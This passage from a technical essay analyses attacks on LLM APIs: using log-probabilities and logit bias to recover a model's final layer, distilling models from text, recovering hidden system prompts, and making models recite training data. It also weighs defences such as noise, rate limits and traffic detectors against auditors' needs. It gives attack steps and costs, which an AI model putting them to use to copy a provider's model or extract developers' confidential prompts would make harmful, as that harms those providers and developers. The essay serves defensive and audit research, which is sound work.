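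The practical advantage is probably much smaller than 96 to 1. A copier would ask thousands of different questions rather than the same one 96 times, and much of the noise would average out across similar questions. When the teacher is almost certain of the next token, the log-probabilities add almost nothing to the token itself. The student may also split words into different tokens from the teacher's, and the copier then has to convert the teacher's probabilities to fit the student's tokens.

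A researcher can measure the gain directly by training two identical student models on the same queries and giving only one of them the log-probabilities. The gain matters even if text alone is enough to copy the model, because a copier who needs fewer queries spends less money and gives the provider fewer chances to notice.

### A benchmark of text-only copying

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of copying a model whose token probabilities the attacker can't see. It therefore can't show what log-probabilities would add, but it gives some idea of how well an attacker can copy a model from text alone. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each attack had 1,000 queries.

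| Attack | How it trains the student | Average accuracy | Similarity to the teacher's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Prefers the teacher's replies to the student's own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | Imitates the teacher's replies directly | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Imitates only the answers, taken out of the replies | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Imitates replies to generated follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |
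| LoRD | Combines the teacher's replies with the student's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Trains against a second model that judges the replies | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Accuracy is an average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The more elaborate methods did no better than SeqKD, the simplest. Model Leeching shows that a student can match the other students' accuracy without sounding like its teacher, and some copiers would want only that accuracy.

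The comparison doesn't include the student's scores before copying, so the accuracies don't show how much it gained. The student was already a capable chat model, and most of its score may have come from its original training. More queries didn't reliably help. Going from 100 to 10,000 queries left accuracy about the same with SeqKD and lowered it with Model Leeching and QEDKS. With SeqKD and SODA, the student's replies also became much less like the teacher's at 10,000 queries. These results are weak evidence about campaigns with millions of queries and much larger students.

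Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences, using two Qwen models as teacher and student. Three of the defences alter the teacher's replies to make them less useful for training. One of these, ADS, limited QEDKS but hardly affected SeqKD or SODA. Another, Trace Rewriting, had a more consistent but modest effect. Two query detectors recognised QEDKS's generated questions but had trouble recognising SeqKD's, which resemble ordinary traffic. Hidden signals placed in the replies often failed to carry over to the student as intended. Translating the replies into French and back before training could weaken one of these signals, but it also lowered the student's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

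A provider can therefore withhold log-probabilities and still have no dependable protection for its text.

Copying a reasoning model from text is harder because the provider hides most of the useful text. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained student models on replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which included only a summary of its reasoning and the final answer. Collecting 10,000 replies cost $173.28. Adding the summaries to the training data often made the students worse, and one student's score on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. Training on full reasoning reconstructed by a second model worked better.

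### What the reported campaigns collected

Model providers' own accounts of large copying campaigns are better evidence of what copiers need. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic has never offered log-probabilities, so anything these companies gained came from text.

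According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which gives a copier scores to use in training. A written grade is much cruder than a list of log-probabilities, but it can cover a whole answer instead of one token. Some copiers also wanted Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, and log-probabilities would not help with that.

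US agencies describe the same kind of activity on a larger scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies that they say took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The advisory's executive summary lists the extraction of reasoning among the advanced tactics and doesn't mention log-probabilities. The campaigns against Claude show that log-probabilities weren't necessary, but copiers may have collected them from the named models that did return them, such as GPT-4o.

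Most of the recent effort by copiers and AI companies has gone into extracting or protecting reasoning text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation that began by early July and aimed to extract reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the measure as the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extracted.

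OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which treats copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises two of its findings. Students trained on a model's exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither model returns log-probabilities, so the improvement must have come from other safeguards.

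The O'Reilly article proposes that providers return log-probabilities for a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Because a list of log-probabilities includes the tokens themselves, this would give copiers the reasoning text, which they now work hard to extract. Returning log-probabilities only for the final answer would give away much less. It would still make imitation somewhat more efficient, which a provider may reasonably want to avoid, but withholding log-probabilities hasn't stopped people from copying Claude.

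### Recovering training data

A model can recite passages from its training data, including private emails and copyrighted text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) measures this risk by how many queries an attacker would need. An API meets the paper's standard at level b if any attacker would need at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it output a protected passage of a given length. At b = 20, that is about a million queries.

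The risk can be estimated from the rank of the correct token at each step. A token ranked r-th has at most a 1 in r chance of being selected, whatever the sampling settings, because at least r − 1 other tokens are at least as likely. If the next five tokens of an email rank first, first, second, first and third, the chance of getting all five in one attempt is at most 1 in 6.

An attacker doesn't need log-probabilities, because the attack succeeds when the model writes the passage, but they can help guide it. If the right word ranks second, the text alone may show only a wrong word. An attacker who suspects the right word can find it in the list of log-probabilities and see that another attempt is worthwhile. The same information helps a provider or copyright owner estimate the risk without running thousands of attempts.

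Liu, Evans and Xiong also prove that the risk of a model reciting protected text is separate from the risk that an outsider can tell whether a document was in the training data. A model with a low risk of the second kind may still recite protected text.

### The argument for leaving the leak open

Finlayson and colleagues think that customers gain more from exposed outputs than providers lose. A customer usually can't tell whether the model behind an API is the one they tested last month. Zhou and colleagues point out that the problem is worse when a reseller stands between the customer and the original provider. They also found that customers can't, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider. A check based on outputs needs nothing from the provider except the outputs.

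The check works because a model's logits occupy only as many dimensions as its hidden state has numbers. The toy model has a hidden dimension of 2, and as a result Perth's lead over Sydney is always half of Canberra's lead over "Sorry", in log-probabilities as well as logits. On the first prompt, for example, Perth is 1 behind Sydney and Canberra is 2 behind "Sorry".

Suppose the provider adds a hidden instruction to every prompt, which changes the hidden state from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The logits for "Sorry", Canberra, Sydney and Perth become 4, 6, 2 and 3. All four have changed, but Perth now leads Sydney by 1 and Canberra leads "Sorry" by 2, so the rule still holds. If the provider had also retrained the final matrix and changed Perth's row from (2, −1) to (2, 0), Perth's logit would be 4, which is 2 more than Sydney's, and the rule would fail.

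Finlayson and colleagues use this to explain what a customer can infer. The output space in the table is the set of all outputs the final matrix can produce.

| Logits for the same prompt | Output space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | A LoRA update |
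| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large one. If a provider applies a LoRA update with 16 dimensions to the final matrix of a model with h = 4,096, the old and new output spaces still share at least 4,080 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a customer could recognise this, but they leave an efficient method to future work. A LoRA update to the earlier layers alone wouldn't change the output space, so the customer would see the same pattern as for a new hidden prompt.

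The output space could also reveal that a company is selling an open model in breach of a non-commercial licence, even if the company disguises the model with a hidden prompt. Two different models are unlikely to share an output space by chance, so a match would be strong evidence. However, the company could fine-tune the model slightly to avoid detection, so the lack of a match would not prove that the company had complied.

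Customers who only want to know whether a model has changed don't need to map its output space, which takes thousands of complete outputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, another ICLR 2026 paper, describes a test that requests a single output token each time and compares the average log-probability of each listed token. It works even though APIs often return slightly different numbers for the same request, and it is cheap enough to run continuously. The test doesn't show how the model has changed, but knowing that it has is often enough reason to repeat old tests. Customers could also detect a change by comparing large samples of text from two dates, but that would cost more.

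Finlayson and colleagues see little harm. They accept that complete outputs help people train imitations and recover hidden prompts, but argue that both threats already existed and that their method only makes them more efficient. Copiers have since imitated models on a huge scale without log-probabilities, which supports their view on imitation.

### Whether small leaks add up

A security team would be less comfortable with "only more efficient", because an attacker can use one leak to exploit another. For example, the map of the output space is close to useless to a competitor on its own, but it lets anyone who wants many complete outputs get them much more cheaply.

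Developers often place confidential instructions before a user's message, and the model's probabilities carry traces of them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* presents PILS, a method that recovers these prompts from the probabilities at several successive tokens. PILS builds on the finding by Finlayson and colleagues that the model's output space has few dimensions, which lets it compress each complete list of log-probabilities without losing information and study several lists together. Chen and Gong combined two features that look harmless separately, logit bias and ordinary rounding, to recover a number that log-probabilities hide.

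The worry about combined leaks has some support, but it applies more to some kinds of access than others. PILS exposes a developer's instructions, not the model's weights or abilities. The map and the cheap complete outputs it makes possible require far more than 20 log-probabilities per position, which on a commercial API means using logit bias. Without logit bias, an attacker can't build the map, though a short list of log-probabilities may still reveal something minor, such as numerical precision. Customers also can't identify a model by its output space, because that requires the same complete outputs, but tracking the log-probabilities of a single token would still work.

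## Can an API block extraction and still serve an auditor?

A provider can block the known attacks on a model's final layer and still return the 20 log-probabilities that an auditor reads. Distillation is much harder to block, because a copier's requests can look just like an auditor's.

| Defence | Extraction of the final layer | Distillation | Cost to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks known attacks | No effect | Can't force a choice between answers |
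| Allow only a list of banned tokens | Blocks them if bans don't affect log-probabilities | No effect | Small |
| Forbid logit bias together with log-probabilities | 10 to 15 times dearer | No effect | Very small |
| Withhold log-probabilities, keep logit bias | 10 to 15 times dearer | Less efficient | Loses the ranked answers |
| Return fewer tokens | Up to 19 times dearer | Less efficient | Loses lower-ranked answers |
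| Limit requests per prompt | Blocks it unless attackers use many accounts | Little effect | Small |
| Add noise | Can hide the hidden dimension | Less efficient if the noise is strong | Scrambles close answers |
| Detect suspicious traffic | Depends on the signals used | Catches unusual question sets | May flag the audit |
| Change the architecture | Blocks it | No effect | Small |

### Taking away logit bias

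An attacker needs at least h logits for each prompt to recover the final layer, where h is the size of the model's hidden state. Each new prompt has its own hidden state, which adds h unknowns. If h is 4,096, a list of 20 log-probabilities gives the attacker at most 20 equations for them, so sending more prompts doesn't help. Logit bias gets around this by letting the attacker read the log-probabilities of thousands of tokens for the same prompt.

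In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that there were "no known methods" for recovering complete outputs without logit bias. This still appears to be true in late 2026. Chen and Gong's method uses logit bias instead of log-probabilities, and the prompt-recovery method PILS also assumes an API that accepts logit bias. Carlini and colleagues suggest that unrestricted sampling settings, such as temperature, might leak logits too, but they didn't demonstrate it. Ordinary sampling is far too slow, because measuring a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10% takes 100 million samples.

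If an API scores supplied text, an attacker could submit one prompt with 4,096 different next tokens and read the log-probability of each without using logit bias. The feature that helps auditors most could therefore make extraction possible again. A provider could limit how many different answers a customer may score after the same prompt. A limit of 100 would be more than enough for most audits and far below what the attack needs.

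If an API removes logit bias, auditors can need many more samples. In the baking example, adding 100 to the logits of all four letters forces the model to write one of them without changing their relative probabilities. A hundred samples then measure B's share as precisely as 4,000 would without the bias. Finlayson and colleagues also warn that removing logit bias could make an API much less useful to developers.

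Carlini and colleagues suggest a list of banned tokens as a replacement, and say this would still prevent their attack. Whether it would depends on how the API calculates log-probabilities. If the API recalculates them after a ban, the other tokens' probabilities rise by an amount that reveals the banned token's probability. In the toy model, banning Perth raises "Sorry" from 0.8618 to 0.8668, and 1 − 0.8618/0.8668 gives Perth's probability, 0.0058.

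Carlini and colleagues use the same idea against an API that allows only a bias of −1. That attack takes one request per token but recovers only 6.1 bits of each logit on average, compared with 23 for their four-token method. A provider can stop the leak by reporting log-probabilities calculated before it applies the bans. A ban list would still be useful to an auditor, who could ban "I" in the baking example and see the model begin with B.

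A provider can also offer both logit bias and log-probabilities but refuse requests that combine them. Carlini and colleagues say this would make their attack ten times more expensive, though their query counts suggest nearly fifteen times. OpenAI responded to the attack with a similar restriction, stopping logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. An auditor loses very little under either restriction.

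### Why hiding log-probabilities isn't enough

An API that accepts logit bias leaks logits even if it returns only text, because an attacker can search for the smallest bias that makes a token win. On the toy model's first prompt, Perth needs a bias of 5 to win. The attacker can try 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, which all make Perth win, and then 3.125, which doesn't. Each try halves the remaining range, so 27 tries narrow a range of 100 to less than a millionth.

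Finlayson and colleagues' estimate of $16,384 for this route is probably too low. They allowed only 8 tries per token, apparently because they used a base-10 logarithm where halving requires base 2. With 27 tries, the cost would be about $55,000. Carlini and colleagues' fastest method would reduce it to about $7,600 at the same prices, with somewhat lower precision. An attacker with access to log-probabilities would pay $512.

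Attackers probably can't make this route work with far fewer requests. OpenAI let users bias at most 300 tokens per request, so a reply that shows which of them scored highest carries about 8.2 bits of information. By Carlini and colleagues' formula, which assumes logits are spread evenly over their range, 18 bits of precision takes at least 3 requests per logit, and their method takes 3.7.

However, once somebody has published a map of the model's output space, extracting each new complete output without log-probabilities takes about 15,000 requests instead of 370,000.

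Chen and Gong's rounding attack has a simpler remedy. Under conditions they set out, a provider can hide the number shared by all the logits by subtracting the largest logit from each one before adding any bias. This doesn't change the log-probabilities, so auditors still get the same information.

Shortening the list of log-probabilities also makes extraction dearer without stopping it. Because the reference token takes one place, a list of 20 lets an attacker measure 19 tokens per request, and a list of 2 only one. Even a single log-probability is enough. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes finding the smallest bias that makes a token win, then combining it with the top token's original log-probability. For Perth, this gives −0.149 − 5 = −5.149. (The paper adds the bias where it should subtract it.)

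An auditor loses more from a short list. In the baking example, a list of one shows only "I". If the API doesn't accept logit bias, shortening the list adds no real protection for the final layer, because 20 values per prompt are already far too few to extract it.

### How many requests each side needs

Finding a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes at least 4,096 logits on each of 4,096 prompts, or about 16.8 million logits. If the API returns four logits per request, the attacker needs about 4.2 million requests, while an audit of 1,000 questions may need only 1,000 requests.

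| Task | Requests |
|---|---|
| Audit of 1,000 questions, each asked once | 1,000 |
| The same audit with 4 option orders and 10 wordings | 40,000 |
| Finding h = 4,096, one token per reply | 4.2 million |
| Finding h = 4,096, 100 tokens per reply | 42,000 |
| Distillation in a recent benchmark | 1,000 |

An auditor and an attacker can send nearly the same number of requests, so a provider that counts only requests could confuse them. A careful auditor repeats each question with different wordings and option orders, which adds requests. An attacker can reduce its requests by forcing long replies, in which every token supplies log-probabilities for a new prompt.

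An attacker's requests would still follow a different pattern from an auditor's. The attacker would send each of about 41 prompts 1,024 times, with a different set of biased tokens each time. Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting the number of logit-bias requests for any one prompt to a fifth of an assumed hidden dimension, which is 819 for a dimension of 4,096. Few audits would come near that limit. The provider has to choose the assumed dimension independently of the model's true one, or the limit would reveal it.

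The main difficulty is enforcement. The provider has to record every customer's prompts, and an attacker can split the work among many accounts. Counting requests across all accounts would prevent this but create privacy risks. For example, a customer who reached the limit early could infer that someone else had sent the same prompt.

A limit on all repeated prompts, with or without logit bias, would be harder on auditors who don't have log-probabilities, because they may have to ask the same question hundreds or thousands of times to see a suppressed answer. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes an auditor's traffic look more like an attacker's.

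Based on these numbers, a provider could stop the final-layer attack without stopping most audits, but the same conclusion doesn't follow for distillation. Liu and colleagues' benchmark of text-only copying gives each attack 1,000 queries by default, as many as the example audit, and most of its attacks draw from a pool of ordinary questions. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are less than 4% of 4.2 million. A limit low enough to stop that campaign could also stop a large audit or a busy company's normal work.

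### Noise and the order of answers

Suppose an API adds random noise to each logit in the baking example, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In one draw, "I" gains 0.2, B loses 0.6, A loses 0.5 and D gains 0.7.

| Comparison | Lead before noise | Lead after this draw | Chance that noise reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" over B | 3.86 | 4.66 | 0.3% |
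| B over A | 2.30 | 2.20 | 5% |
| A over D | 0.69 | −0.51 | 31% |

The last column comes from a formula in *Caliber*. If the lead is Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the order stays the same with probability Φ(Δ / (√2 · σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both logits receive noise.

Customers who read only the text would rarely notice this noise, because "I" nearly always stays first. An auditor, who reads the tokens below "I", could still be fairly confident that B ranks above A but would learn little about the order of A and D.

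If the API draws new noise for every request, the auditor can average it away. Averaging sixteen repeats reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 and the chance of reversing A and D to 2.5%. An attacker can also do this, so a provider may prefer noise that stays the same whenever a prompt is repeated.

In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of noise on Mistral-7B, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096. They generated the noise from the hidden state with a secret key, so an attacker couldn't predict it or average it out by repeating a prompt. They then tried to find the hidden dimension from the complete logits for 10,000 random two-token prompts.

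Several simpler schemes failed. Adding the same noise to every prompt or multiplying the logits by random factors left the hidden dimension visible. An attacker could weaken independent noise by averaging about 40 repeated queries. Rounding didn't add useful noise either, as Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimension of LLaMA 7B just as easily when they stored its weights in 8 or 4 bits.

Boyle and colleagues got their best results by applying the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), to the logits and then adding noise to a quarter of them. The table includes MMLU scores because the model also generated its text from the altered logits. "Probability moved" is the share of the total probability that shifted between tokens.

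| Change to the logits | MMLU score | Agreement on the top 50 tokens | Probability moved | Stopped all attacks tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 100% | 0% | No |
| Noise on a quarter of the tokens | 55.3% | 85% | 14% | Yes |
| Softplus only | 57.8% | 100% | 48% | No |
| Softplus, then noise on a quarter of the tokens | 56.6% | 94% | 50% | Yes |

The last method preserves the order of answers well but distorts the size of their leads. Before applying softplus, it multiplies the logits by a factor that varies between 1 and 4 from prompt to prompt. Canberra's lead over Sydney, originally 2, could become anything from 1.7 to 8.0 even before noise is added. An auditor could still see which answer ranked higher, but couldn't compare leads across questions to check that the model was responding to the subject. The tests measured only whether an attacker could find the hidden dimension,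 so they don't show that the method prevents distillation.

Few defences alter a language model's outputs in this way. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of how answer-grading models can be copied, attributes this to most APIs returning only text, which a provider can't change much without making it worse.

*Caliber* aims to prevent distillation by adding noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged. It trained three smaller models on the scores that a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, gave to the answer letters of 12,042 MMLU questions. It set the noise so that the teacher would keep about 95%, 85% or 75% of its normal accuracy.

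| Noise setting | Teacher's accuracy as the customer sees it | 0.5B student | 1.5B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 44.1% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| No noise | 72.0% | 51.1% | 62.1% | 67.8% |
| Keep 95% | 68.2% | 48.9% | 61.7% | 67.9% |
| Keep 85% | 61.2% | 48.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| Keep 75% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 62.9% |

Mild noise hardly affected the two larger students. The strongest noise removed all their gains, but an auditor whose account had been flagged would have measured the teacher's accuracy as 53.1% instead of 72.0%. In a test of dangerous knowledge, an error that large could make a capable model look safe. The strongest noise changed the teacher's top answer 39.1% of the time overall, and 59.8% of the time on the 20% of questions where its top two answers were closest.

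*Caliber* also calculates how many requests a copier needs to reduce the noise. If the API draws fresh noise for each request, the copier needs at least 16 requests to cut the noise variance on one question to a sixteenth, whatever method it uses. In a test with image classifiers, 16 requests per image raised the copy's accuracy from 50.0% to 60.4%, almost the 60.5% it reached without a defence. When repeated requests for an image got the same noise each time, repetition didn't help, and the copy scored 50.3%.

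Distillation as a whole could require less than this, because a student model can average out some of the noise by learning from many different questions. A copier or an auditor could also reword each question to get new noise.

### Detecting suspicious traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that looks for copying without needing examples of attacks. It represents the meaning of each question as a list of numbers and measures how much a window of 1,500 questions, taken together, differs from past ordinary traffic.

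In tests on 14 pairings of attack questions with ordinary ones, the detector flagged 0.3% of the ordinary windows and every window that consisted entirely of attack questions. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the questions were attacks, and 59.0% when the share was 5%. Detection was much worse with smaller windows. On five of the pairings, with a 10% share of attack questions, the detection rate fell from 93.6% for windows of 1,500 questions to 4.8% for windows of 100.

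The benchmark of text-only copying used batches of only 50 questions, which may partly explain why the same kind of detector had trouble there with SeqKD's ordinary-looking questions.

The detector may flag an auditor more readily than someone who is copying the model carefully. It did best on questions that followed a template or kept to one subject, and an audit of dangerous biology usually does both. Liu, Guo and Dong didn't test it on audits, but its false-alarm rate on audits is probably higher than the 0.3% for ordinary traffic.

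Copiers can also adapt by choosing questions closer to ordinary traffic. In one test, this reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, although the copy's accuracy also fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. An auditor using a standard benchmark can't change the questions as freely.

If an extraction detector wrongly flags an auditor, adding noise to the scores does more harm than a ban, because the auditor may publish plausible but altered scores without realizing the test has failed. An auditor can guard against this by including control questions with known log-probabilities. Under vetted access, the provider could exempt the auditor's account from the detector.

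The final-layer attack should be easier to detect than distillation, because it sends the same prompt hundreds of times with different biases. But this detector checks only the prompts, not the bias settings. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers have often evaded earlier detectors of this kind.

### Changing the architecture

The final-layer attack depends on the hidden state being shorter than the list of logits. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing this condition by splitting the final layer in two, with a nonlinear function between the parts and a middle stage wider than the vocabulary. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second part would need at least 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary final layer with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

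An easier option is to disguise the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues added columns to the final matrix of GPT-2 Small and random numbers to its hidden state, which made its hidden dimension look like 1,024 instead of 768. They kept the additions small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions, so an auditor would lose almost nothing. But if the random numbers change with every request, an attacker could probably expose the disguise by averaging the responses to repeated requests.

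Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs that avoid the problem, including models that process text as bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, far fewer than the numbers in a large model's hidden state, so the outputs are no longer confined to a small part of the possible space. To switch, the provider would have to train a new model. An auditor could still score whole answers by adding up the log-probabilities of their bytes, but a top-20 list would show possible next letters instead of words or pieces of words.
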